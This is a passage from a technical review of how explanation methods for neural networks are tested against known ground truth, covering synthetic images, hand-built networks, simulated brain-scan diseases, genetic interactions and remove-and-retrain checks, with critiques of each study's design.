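- For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of every point from the centre. To remove a part, they erased it from the silhouette and traced the outline again.
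- For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of sine curves exceeds 0.6. Here, "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step.

They measured the overlap between each heatmap and the recorded changes, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means they did not test the method on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
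|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

RISE averages the model's output over many random masks, T-SHAP applies SHAP to stretches of time, and LORE derives its scores from simple rules that approximate the model near one input.

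No method did well everywhere. On the silhouettes, the overlap varied so much between images (a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the three gradient-based methods) that the small differences between methods mean little. A second score based on AUC-ROC reversed the order. LIME reached 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the rest scored between 0.50 and 0.57, close to chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. These two methods can therefore find the bird without finding the parts the network uses.

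The 0.98 for gradients on tables doesn't show that gradients explain tables better than SHAP does. The ground truth comes from lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change, which is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient. It is therefore nearly the same quantity that the method computes.

The time-series classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because they measure what the model does, whether or not it is right. This is an advantage over a fixed mask, which is meaningful only if the model has learned the task.

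#### When removal gives the wrong answer

Removing one part at a time can miss redundant features. Suppose a network in the three-pixel example outputs 1, for the first group, whenever pixel 1 or pixel 2 is bright. In an image where both are bright, darkening either one changes nothing, so both get g = 0. Darkening both changes the output from 1 to 0. The network uses these pixels, but the recorded ground truth gives them no importance, so a heatmap that marks them would fail.

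If the network instead requires both pixels to be bright, darkening either one lowers the output by 1. These two changes add up to 2, although darkening both pixels only lowers the output from 1 to 0. Researchers could test every combination of parts and divide the total change using Shapley values, which would give each pixel 0.5 in both cases. Six bird parts have only 64 combinations, but 30 have over a billion. Using Shapley values as the ground truth would also favour SHAP, which estimates them.

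The result also depends on what replaces the missing part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common ways to define an absent feature: give it one fixed value, average over values from a reference set, or average over the values that fit the remaining features. Take a network whose output is the value of pixel 1, and an image from the bright group. Replacing the pixel with 0 gives g = 1. Averaging over both groups, if they are equally common, gives g = 0.5. Averaging over the values that fit the rest of the image gives g = 0, because pixel 2 is still bright and the two pixels always match, so pixel 1 can only be 1.

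FunnyBirds avoids some of this ambiguity because its program can draw what is behind each part. A real brain scan has no known background behind the hippocampus. FunnyBirds also depends on training with incomplete birds, so if researchers apply the method to a network that has already been trained, they may create inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Setting the weights by hand

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues design a network for a simple task and calculate its weights themselves instead of training it, so they know which pixels it uses. The network has to identify the most common colour among the patches in an image, ignoring the background.

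It first needs to recognise a colour, which is a triple of whole numbers for red, green and blue. Its units use the standard ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For a whole number x, the expression

I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the detector for "greater than N" from the one for "greater than N − 1" leaves 1 only when x is exactly N. Three such detectors, one for each number, are added together. If all three respond, the sum is 3, and the network subtracts 2, so that only an exact match gives 1. Further layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore counts equally, either for the colour in question or against it.

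Zhang and colleagues required an F1 score of at least 0.5. Small choices in the settings often decided whether a method passed:

- Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 for each of the three numbers).
- LIME failed or passed depending on the software that divided the image into segments.
- DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it.

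If an explanation method fails here, the error can't come from the network having learned something unexpected, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A method that passes may still fail on other networks.

They used the same setup to examine scores that remove or insert pixels and measure the model's response. They added units that disturb the output whenever a pixel has an unfamiliar colour, to imitate how trained networks react to strange inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by each score and compared each ranking with the true one. Adding the units lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for a score that inserts pixels step by step, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for one that deletes pixels. This supports the decision to include incomplete birds in the FunnyBirds training set.

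Lee and colleagues also build networks by hand, each for a single behaviour, such as two features that cancel each other out. One test uses features that add the same amount to every class score and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used software library Captum, gave these features large scores. The cause was Captum's code, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, but with a trained network it would have been easy to attribute the scores to the network instead. Correcting the code reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

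#### Do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on trained networks, so we can check this. The table shows the mean squared error of the heatmaps, so lower is better.

| Test | Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that cancel out | Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Features that cancel out | Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
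| Features that interact | Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Features that interact | Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Logical OR | Input × gradient | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Logical OR | Shapley value sampling | 0.010 | 0.034 |

Shapley value sampling had similar errors on the hand-built and trained networks in the first two tests, but the gradient-based methods did not. When features cancel out in the hand-built network, they push a hidden unit to zero, where its gradient is also zero, so these methods miss the features' importance. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so less of the importance is lost. On the OR test, the error of input × gradient was about 50 times as large on the hand-built network as on the trained one. A researcher who tested only the hand-built network would reject the method much more firmly than its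 results on trained networks justify.

The trained networks didn't learn their tasks perfectly, which confounds the comparison. Some of their higher errors may come from heatmaps that correctly describe a slightly wrong network, which is the problem hand-built networks were meant to remove.

Known weights also don't determine how much importance each feature deserves. Lee and colleagues calculate their ground-truth values by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, and measuring the effect on the output. Their benchmark therefore depends on the choice of reference value, even though they know every weight.

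## What do simulations of brain scans and patient data show?

The shapes and blobs in the earlier benchmarks leave out much of what makes brain scans difficult. In a real scan, neighbouring voxels have similar values, distant regions vary together, and every structure differs in size and shape from person to person. A fully artificial scan would probably miss some of this. It is easier to take real scans and insert an artificial disease into half of them. This semi-simulated data keeps the real anatomy, smoothness and variation between people, and the researchers know where the disease effect is because they put it there.

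A more natural background alone can change the results. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) reports that attribution methods scored lower, even on the simplest tasks, when natural images replaced the plain black background of its test pictures.

### Images that only resemble brain data

Some simulations copy the shape of a brain but use no real brain data or anatomy. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) generated 2,500 images, each with 5,290 features arranged in the outline of a brain slice. Only 53 of the features were informative. Integrated gradients gave all positive scores with one baseline and some negative scores with another, so a researcher who wanted to know whether a higher value points towards the disease could get opposite answers depending on the baseline.

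The earlier study *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2020) used simpler images to work out what a correct heatmap of brain activity should contain. Networks had to recognise which task a person was doing from a map of brain activity. The simulated maps have 32 by 32 pixels and belong to class A, B or C. Each class has six active squares: one active only in that class, two each shared with one other class, and three active in every class.

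The last three squares are active but carry no information about the class, so a correct heatmap should leave them blank. McClure and colleagues therefore defined the true pattern for a class as its template minus the average of the three templates. For class A, a square that is active only in A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a square that is active in A and B gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A square that is active in all three classes gets 0, and one that is active in B and C but not in A gets −2/3.

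All the models classified the test images perfectly, but their heatmaps differed. Gradient × input correlated least with the true pattern. The input in an inactive square is zero apart from noise, so multiplying by it removes most of the negative evidence. The best heatmaps were the gradients of a network with adversarial training, which adds a small disturbance to each training image, chosen to change the network's output the most.

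This comparison favours gradients because, when the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the gradient of an ideal classifier is on average proportional to the same difference between templates. A gradient map can therefore match the true pattern, unlike a gradient × input map.

McClure and colleagues repeated the comparison on real activity maps of seven tasks from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of scans of healthy adults. These maps contained no planted differences, so they judged each explanation against the difference between a person's map for one task and the same person's average over all tasks. Gradient × input again came last and adversarial training first. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, brought a clear gain on the real maps, although it had brought no significant gain on the simulated ones.

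### A brightened hippocampus

Wang and colleagues, whose comparison with earlier findings is described in the first section, also ran a test on semi-simulated scans. They made two datasets of 10,000 images each, one from a single healthy scan and the other from scans of 250 healthy people, with 40 images per person.

In half of the images, they raised the brightness of the hippocampus by a random amount between 0 and 2,500, on a scale where the average brightness of the single scan was 2,600. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 2,000 to every image and smoothed the result. A tenth of these simulated patients received an increase of less than 250, an eighth of the standard deviation of the noise at a single voxel, so some errors were unavoidable. The best convolutional network classified 91% of the images from one scan correctly, and 90.1% of those from 250 people. A support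 vector machine, a type of linear classifier, reached 87% and 87.5%.

To score a heatmap, Wang and colleagues kept the voxels above a threshold and computed the Dice overlap with the hippocampus:

Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (highlighted voxels + hippocampus voxels)

A Dice overlap of 1 is a perfect match. If the highlighted region is as large as the hippocampus, an overlap of 0.8 means that 80% of the region lies inside the hippocampus. The support vector machine's weights served as its heatmap.

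| Heatmap | One scan | 250 people |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| LRP | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| Weights of the support vector machine | 0.694 | 0.744 |

Integrated gradients performed best on both datasets. The weights of the simple linear model beat LRP and guided Grad-CAM on the dataset made from copies of a single scan, but performed worst on the more realistic dataset. A researcher who had tested only on the first dataset might have concluded that LRP and guided Grad-CAM were less useful than the linear model's weights.

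All four overlaps were higher with 250 people, so variation between people, unlike photographs in the background, did not make the heatmaps worse. The reason is unclear, but each column comes from different trained models, and those trained on 250 people may have relied on more of the hippocampus.

The absolute numbers make the heatmaps look better than they are. For each heatmap, Wang and colleagues tried 850 versions (17 levels of smoothing times 50 thresholds) and reported the one that best matched the hippocampus. Nobody could choose the best version this way with real patients.

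On the real Alzheimer's scans, integrated gradients also came first, with an overlap of 0.550 with the map of known damage. Guided Grad-CAM reached 0.540, LRP 0.502 and the support vector machine 0.479. The simulation makes it more believable that integrated gradients really was the best of the four. But it can't show how much of the drop from 0.80 in the simulation to 0.55 on real scans comes from errors in the heatmap and how much from using a map of average damage as the standard.

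### A simulated disease made of two deformations

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, so brightening it is an odd way to imitate the disease. Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, changed the shape of the brain instead. They used 3,841 scans of 1,289 people, some with Parkinson's disease, and ignored the real diagnoses. They randomly assigned each person to a healthy group or a simulated-disease group. In each scan from the disease group, they then either shrank white matter in the cerebellum or deformed the right ventricle, choosing at random because real diseases also differ between patients.

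A convolutional network classified 99.8% of the test scans correctly. The groups were drawn at random, so only the simulated deformations should distinguish them, and the network must have used those deformations. Yet the average heatmap from integrated gradients marked both deformed and unaltered regions.

Arudkar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the heatmap marked untouched regions. The network may have learned chance patterns in the training data, or it may need healthy anatomy as a frame of reference for judging the rest. The first seems less likely to matter much, because chance patterns would not help the network classify new people, and it made almost no mistakes on them. If the second is right, the untouched regions are suppressor variables and the heatmap is correct. Alternatively, integrated gradients may have marked them by mistake. The comparison was by eye, without an overlap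 score, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was.

They also object that a heatmap doesn't show what kind of change matters, since a region could be important for its shape, brightness or texture. Their method trains a network to deform a scan until the classifier's prediction changes. It resembles the simulators of Liu and colleagues, but it can only move tissue, not brighten or dim it.

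When this method turned diseased scans into healthy ones, the average deformation showed both planted features. When it turned healthy scans into diseased ones, the average showed only one. This is not strictly an error, since one deformation is enough to make a healthy scan look diseased, but a reader who saw only this map would miss the other feature. Deformations computed separately for each diseased scan changed the network's classification every time, while the average deformation did so in only 37.7% of cases, because a scan with a damaged cerebellum needs different changes from one with a deformed ventricle.

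Arudkar and colleagues also checked which parts of these deformations the classifier responded to. They divided the brain into five regions, then either kept the deformation in only one region or removed it from that region. For the simulated disease, a single region was both necessary and sufficient in more than 99% of the scans. That region contains both planted features, so the check confirms their location only roughly.

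In the same check on a classifier for real Parkinson's disease, no region was necessary, but deforming the region around the midbrain was enough to change the classifier's answer for 93% of healthy scans and 99% of patients' scans. One would expect this from redundant features. The simulated disease had no redundant features because each diseased scan had only one deformation.

### Inventing the labels instead of the lesions

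Editing a scan can leave traces that a network might use. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using about 45,000 unedited scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with invented labels.

They began with measurements of single regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Such measurements rise and fall together across the brain, partly because some people have larger heads, so a network could estimate one region from another. To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues predicted each measurement from those of other regions and kept only the remainder:

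corrected measurement = measured value − value predicted from other regions

In some tasks, the network had to predict one corrected measurement. In others, it had to recognise an "artificial disease", which a person had if one corrected measurement was high and another was low. The networks recognised these diseases with an accuracy of 80% to 83%. This was only 5 to 8 percentage points better than always answering "healthy", which would have been right 75% of the time because there were about three healthy people for every patient.

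Grad-CAM often failed to find the right region. LRP marked large areas outside it, and Siegel and colleagues suspect that it responds to high-contrast boundaries such as those of the ventricles. SmoothGrad was the most reliable. On ordinary photographs, however, LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad, so a method's success on photographs is a poor guide to its success on brain scans.

Regions outside the target can help a network make its prediction, so Siegel and colleagues go too far in treating any importance there as an error of the attribution method. A corrected measurement is the difference between one region's value and the value predicted from the other regions. A network that estimates both values can calculate this difference more accurately, and the other regions then act as suppressor variables.

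To confirm that the signal was local, the team removed the target region from the scans, and the networks could no longer predict the measurement. This does not rule out suppressors outside the target, because they would also be useless once the target region was gone. Some of what LRP marked outside the target may therefore have been correct.

The ranking also conflicts with the other simulations. LRP did fairly well on the brightened hippocampus. Gradient × input, the most basic form of LRP, came last for McClure and colleagues but did well here. Siegel and colleagues therefore blame the more elaborate LRP rules, which other researchers had tuned on photographs, rather than LRP itself. Wang and colleagues used a different rule, which may explain part of the disagreement. A claim that LRP works on brain scans is therefore of little use without the rule and the kind of difference in the data.

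### Interactions between genes

Simulations are also useful for patient data without images. Orlenko and Moore, whose result for pairs of genetic variants appeared in the first section, also simulated variants that act in threes. Their software starts with random formulas that turn a person's variants into a diagnosis, then alters and recombines the formulas over many rounds. It keeps those with the highest information gain, which for two variants X and Y and a disease Z is

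information gain = I(X, Y; Z) − I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the XOR images of XAI-TRIS, where only the two shapes together reveal the group, the information gain is one bit, the maximum for two groups.

Orlenko and Moore generated 100 datasets for each setting and trained a random forest on each. The table shows how often each importance score put a variant in its correct place, for 1,000 people, half of them cases.

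| Interaction | True rank | Permutation importance | SHAP | Built-in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variants | 1 | 91% | 82% | 42% |
| Two variants | 2 | 90% | 82% | 42% |
| Three variants | 1 | 79% | 68% | 18% |
| Three variants | 2 | 60% | 52% | 36% |
| Three variants | 3 | 71% | 73% | 18% |

Permutation importance recovered the order best in nearly every row, and with 10,000 people it came first in all five. The built-in score usually put the interacting variants at the top but got their order wrong. The two variants in a pair matter about equally, so 42% is not far from the 50% expected by chance. With three variants, 18% is worse than a random order, which would be right a third of the time. The score could still help a geneticist decide which variants to study together, because that doesn't depend on their order.

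The choice of ground truth also favors permutation importance. To find the true order of importance, Orlenko and Moore shuffled one variant at a time, reapplied the formula and counted how many diagnoses changed. Permutation importance does the same with the random forest, which was almost perfectly accurate in most datasets, so the two calculations are nearly identical.

Real genetic data are much harder to classify. On the Alzheimer's variants, the random forest's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on cases and on controls) was only 62.6%. Each simulated dataset also had only one or two strong interactions, which Orlenko and Moore concede may be too simple for a common disease. They add that permutation importance is sensitive to highly correlated features, but they did not test this. Variants close together on a chromosome are often correlated, and if two are redundant, both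 may look unimportant.

### Altering the features that SHAP had already chosen

A simulation tests an explanation only if researchers choose the planted features independently of it. *c-Triadem* (Jemimah, Abuhantash and AlShehhi, 2025) does not meet this condition, because the researchers picked three of the features that SHAP, the explanation method, had ranked highly for their network: the genes CCNE1 and LCK, and the MMSE, a short test of memory and thinking. The network uses genetic variants, gene activity and clinical tests from 626 ADNI participants to distinguish healthy people from those with mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

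Jemimah and colleagues then simulated data by lowering these three features in half of the subjects, by 20% to 30% for the genes and 1% to 25% for the MMSE. Accuracy rose from 0.893 to 0.9037, and they concluded that the features SHAP had identified are important for accurate predictions.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because strengthening the link between almost any feature and the diagnosis makes the diagnosis easier to predict, whether or not the network relied on that feature before. If SHAP had ranked three useless genes first, the same procedure could have raised the accuracy and seemed to confirm them. The study did not alter any low-ranked features for comparison. It reports only the accuracy and related scores on the simulated data, not whether SHAP ranked the altered features higher than before, which a test of SHAP would need to measure.

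The gain is also small. The original test set had about 188 people, and if the simulated one was the same size, the gain is only two people. The simulation altered CCNE1 as a genetic variant and LCK as gene activity, but the SHAP results highlight LCK among the variants and CCNE1 among the activities, so the two may have been mixed up.

In a fairer test, researchers would choose the features at random, link them to the label, train a new network and then check whether SHAP finds them. If they planted only well-known Alzheimer's genes instead, they couldn't tell whether SHAP would find an unknown one.

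### What remains unrealistic

The brightened hippocampus is always in nearly the same place, and the two deformations are always at the same coordinates, but strokes and tumours can occur in many places. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) varied the lesion positions in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. Gjølbye and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, describe each image as a slice from one of 1,007 healthy adults' scans, with three to five artificial lesions at random positions. The lesions are compact in one group and irregular in the other, so the network has to judge their shape. However, the mask covers all the lesions, so a heatmap that highlights every lesion gets a full score without showing that shape distinguishes the groups.

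These lesions are blobs of smoothed noise and don't look much like real disease. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) trained two image generators to draw more natural lesions inside a box that the user places on a healthy scan. Every pixel outside the box stays the same, so the location of the difference is certain. But the generators were trained on the artificial lesions of Oliveira and colleagues, not on real ones. Wilming and colleagues propose using real lesions as the next step.

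Wilming and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a standard network extracts from them. For one generator, the distance to diseased images was 41.69 for generated images and 41.75 for healthy ones, so by this measure the generated images were hardly closer to the diseased ones. For the other generator, the generated images were slightly further from the diseased ones than healthy images were (7.61 against 5.84). Wilming and colleagues reply that unchanged healthy tissue dominates the measure, which is fair, but it leaves visual inspection as the main evidence of realism. They also found artefacts inside the box in some images. A classifier could learn to recognise these artefacts instead of the lesion, and a heatmap that marked them would still agree with the mask.

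Real diseases also have less uniform effects. Damage usually spreads over several regions, to different degrees in each patient, and often resembles ordinary ageing. Simulated diseases are much easier for networks to classify. Using the same network design and the same participants, Arudkar and colleagues reached 99.8% on the simulated disease and 77.9% on Parkinson's disease. An attribution method that works on simulated diseases may therefore still fail on real ones, where the evidence is fainter.

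The largest difference between the simulated and patient data is confounding. Arudkar and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so age and scanner could differ between the groups only by chance. Siegel and colleagues removed such influences on purpose. Real patient data are seldom free of them. In the Parkinson's data, all the patients came from one study, but only about a sixth of the healthy people in the training set did. A network could partly separate the groups by recognising the study, for instance from the properties of its scanners. Tests on the simulated disease don't show what a heatmap would look like in that case.

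Researchers could also plant a confounder, as Adeli and colleagues did with their blobs. They could take most of the "patients" from one scanner and most of the "healthy" people from another, insert a weak lesion, and confirm that the network uses differences between the scanners. A good attribution method should mark the traces of the scanner as well as the lesion, although those traces may spread over the whole image and have no clear mask.

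## How is a classifier run again on the highlighted regions, and what has this found?

In real scans, researchers don't know exactly which regions the disease has changed, so they test heatmaps with the second check, re-classification, in which a classifier gets only the highlighted regions. Researchers can run this check in several ways, which can give very different results.

### Choices that affect the result

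Researchers can average a group's heatmaps and keep the same regions for everyone. This suits tables and aligned brain scans, where a given position corresponds to the same feature or brain area in every example. They can instead keep different regions for each person, which works better for lesions that can appear anywhere. However, the position of the kept regions then varies between people and may itself reveal the diagnosis (mask leakage).

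Researchers also have to choose the classifier. It can be the original one, a copy trained from scratch on the masked inputs, the original with some further training, or a different kind of classifier. A different kind gives independent evidence that the regions are informative, but weaker evidence that the original network used them.

An image network needs a value at every pixel, so researchers have to fill the hidden parts, often with zero or the average colour of the dataset. If the data is a table and the same features are selected for everyone, they can delete the other columns instead.

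Finally, the second accuracy is most usefully compared with the accuracy on the same amount of data chosen at random. Guessing and the accuracy on the full input give the two ends of the scale. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found that networks could still classify photographs well from a random tenth of the pixels, so a high accuracy on a highlighted tenth would prove little by itself.

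Whether a heatmap beats a random choice of pixels can depend on how researchers make the random choice. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy was 61.95% when they removed scattered pixels and 5.33% when they removed a single rectangle of the same area, although neither choice used any information about a network. Removing scattered pixels leaves traces of every part of the bird, while a large rectangle usually covers most of it.

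Researchers must select the regions using different people from those on whom they test the rerun classifier, because using the same people for both inflates the measured accuracy.

### Why the original classifier may fail on masked inputs

Suppose a classifier adds up the brightness of ten voxels. Each voxel has a brightness of 1 in healthy people and 0.8 in patients, so the sums are 10 and 8, and the classifier diagnoses the disease when the sum is below 9. If researchers keep two voxels and set the other eight to zero, the sums drop to 2 and 1.6, and the classifier diagnoses everyone with the disease.

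The two voxels still separate the groups perfectly. The classifier fails only because its threshold is wrong for masked scans, and a new classifier trained on masked scans would have a threshold of 1.8. In this example, filling the hidden voxels with their average of 0.9 would also help, because the sums would then be 9.2 and 8.8.

A deep network can misclassify an image because it looks unfamiliar, even when the removed pixels are filled in with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, where it classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. They then replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. The original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. More than four fifths of the original network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

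Retraining helps because the training and test images now have the same gaps, so the network can learn to ignore them. Hooker and colleagues also tested this on simulated data with 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether the signal z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal. The noise η affects all 16 features, to a degree set by d, and ε is independent noise. The team removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the features containing the signal had been removed first, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

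However, the original model relied on the 12 features as suppressor variables, using them to cancel noise they share with the four informative features. This noise is typically about ten times as strong as the signal, so the original model did badly without them. A new model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with each other.

Hooker and colleagues regard the result with retraining as the correct one, and it is if the aim is to find the features that carry information about the label. Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model. A heatmap that marked the suppressors would have been right about the original model, but the retrained model's accuracy would not show this.

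### Retain and Retrain on recordings of brain activity

Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, applied re-classification to functional MRI (fMRI), which records activity throughout the brain over several minutes. They used recordings of people at rest from three public collections:

| Condition | Patients | Healthy people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
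| Autism | 314 | 255 | 569 |
| Schizophrenia | 160 | 151 | 311 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 186 | 186 | 372 |

They call their method Retain and Retrain. It has six steps.

1. Reduce each recording to the activity of 53 brain networks over time, and train a neural network to separate patients from healthy people.
2. Score every brain network at every time point, using integrated gradients or a version that averages the scores over noisy copies of the input.
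3. For each person, keep the 5% of values with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Calculate the correlation between every pair of brain networks from what remains, which gives 1,378 numbers per person.
5. Train a support vector machine on these correlations and test it on people it has not seen, with the same division into training and test groups as for the neural network.
6. Repeat the last three steps with a random 5% of the values.

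In all three conditions, the support vector machine separated patients from healthy people significantly better with the highlighted 5% than with the random 5%. Rahman and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. They plot the AUCs but don't state the values in the text.

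The team also compared neural networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on general patterns of brain activity from 700 healthy people. Pretraining helped most when there were few patients, sometimes only 15 people per group. In most of these cases, the pretrained networks also highlighted data that the support vector machine could classify better. This is encouraging because a network that has learned more about a disease should produce a more useful heatmap.

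#### How strong is the comparison with random data?

The random 5% is an easy standard to beat. Estimating the correlation between two brain networks requires nonzero values from both at the same time points. If a program keeps 5% of the values at random, both networks keep their value at only one time point in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). The correlations then come almost entirely from zeros and contain very little information that the support vector machine can use.

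The highlighted values were often less scattered, and for patients with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease they were concentrated in short periods. This makes it more likely that values from several brain networks are kept at the same moments. Part of the advantage could therefore come from better estimates of the correlations, which an arbitrary short period might also have provided. Rahman and colleagues give better estimates as the reason for the improvement they saw when they kept more of the random data.

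The autism result is more convincing in this respect, because the highlighted values were spread over time in both groups and a classifier still did better on them than on random values. A stricter comparison for all three conditions would shift each person's highlighted pattern to a different time, keeping its shape but changing the data it selects.

The article is also unclear about how the team ranked the values. One passage describes ranking by magnitude, which treats strong evidence against the predicted group as important, while another describes ranking by signed score, which would put that evidence last. The data kept can differ greatly between the two methods.

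### Dementia studies that reused the regions

Researchers had reused highlighted regions before Rahman and colleagues named the procedure. In their review, Martin and colleagues found four dementia studies in this category, three of which concern brain scans.

Chyzhyk, Savio and Graña (2014) selected features of MRI scans with a "wrapper", which trains a classifier on many different sets of features and keeps the sets that classify best. Re-classification is therefore part of the search, and because the search selects for accuracy, only tests on new patients can confirm that the selected features classify well. Vigneron and colleagues (2016), in *Alzheimer's disease brain areas*, used machine learning to locate affected areas and then used those areas as inputs to a classifier.

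Lian and colleagues (2020) combined the two tasks. According to *PlgFormer*, a later paper on diagnosis from MRI, their network automatically identifies informative patches in whole-brain scans. If such a network classifies well, its patches are useful for diagnosis. This doesn't test an attribution method, though, because the network was designed to find the patches and there is no separate heatmap to examine.

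### Removing the highlighted regions instead

Other researchers remove the highlighted regions instead of keeping them, a check that Böhle and colleagues proposed for brain scans. Keeping only the highlighted regions tests whether they are enough for the task. Removing them tests whether the remaining regions are also enough, so accuracy should fall after removal if the heatmap is good.

Hooker and colleagues call the removal test ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They used it to test 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and two other photo collections, one of birds and one of food, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the highest-scoring pixels. They made 540 altered datasets for the two tests and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

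Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than randomly chosen pixels, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than a Sobel edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, was no improvement. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance instead of their average.

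The evidence against some of the most popular methods may be weaker than it looks, because the comparison has the weakness that Song and colleagues found. Hooker and colleagues' random pixels were scattered, but they noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. A method that removes compact areas may have an advantage over scattered pixels even when it selects those areas badly.

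Song and colleagues tested this by blurring heatmaps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring improved the ROAR score, meaning that the retrained network was less accurate, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't have added information about what the network relied on. It can reduce noise in a heatmap and make it a better guide, so some of the improvements may be real. But a good ROAR score may partly reflect how smooth the heatmap is.

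#### Why keeping separates the methods less

Hooker and colleagues found that the methods' results were much closer together when they kept the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and concluded that keeping is the weaker test. This may be because keeping pixels leaves less room to improve on a random choice. In their experiments, accuracy was 63.53% with a random tenth of each ImageNet photograph and 76.68% with the whole photograph, so even a perfect heatmap could gain only about 13 points by choosing the tenth well. Removing nine tenths according to a good heatmap could in principle lower accuracy from 63.53% to almost nothing.

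The removal test is harder to pass for the same reason. If a network relies on a bird's head but the tail also identifies the species, a new network trained on images without the head can learn to use the tail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. A sharp drop would show that some features were redundant, but not which of them the original network had used.

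### Negative scores that stay behind

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that negative scores make ROAR unfair to many methods. A negative score means that a feature counts against the class. When features are ranked from highest to lowest score, those that matter least are in the middle, with scores near zero, and those that count most strongly against the class are at the bottom. Removing the top 90% therefore leaves the most negative 10%, which may be highly informative.

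Handwritten digits show how removing the highest-scoring pixels can reveal the class. A 1 and a 7 both contain a downward stroke. In an image of a 1, the stroke is the main evidence for the digit, so it has a high score and ROAR removes it. In an image of a 7, the stroke by itself looks like a 1, so it has a negative score and stays. After the removal, only the 7s have the stroke, so a new network can now recognise a 7 from the stroke alone, and the heatmaps get a bad result even though they were correct.

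Cai and colleagues prove that a shared feature can become more informative in this way, although their proof assumes, for simplicity, that the feature disappears completely from the other class.

Even part of the right object can have a negative score. Image networks usually turn their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so raising the score for one class lowers the probability of the others. Suppose a patch of fur adds 1 to the raw score for "cat" and 2 to the score for "dog". If the two scores were equal before, the probability of "cat" falls from 50% to 27%. The fur supports "cat", but it lowers the final probability of "cat" because it supports "dog" more.

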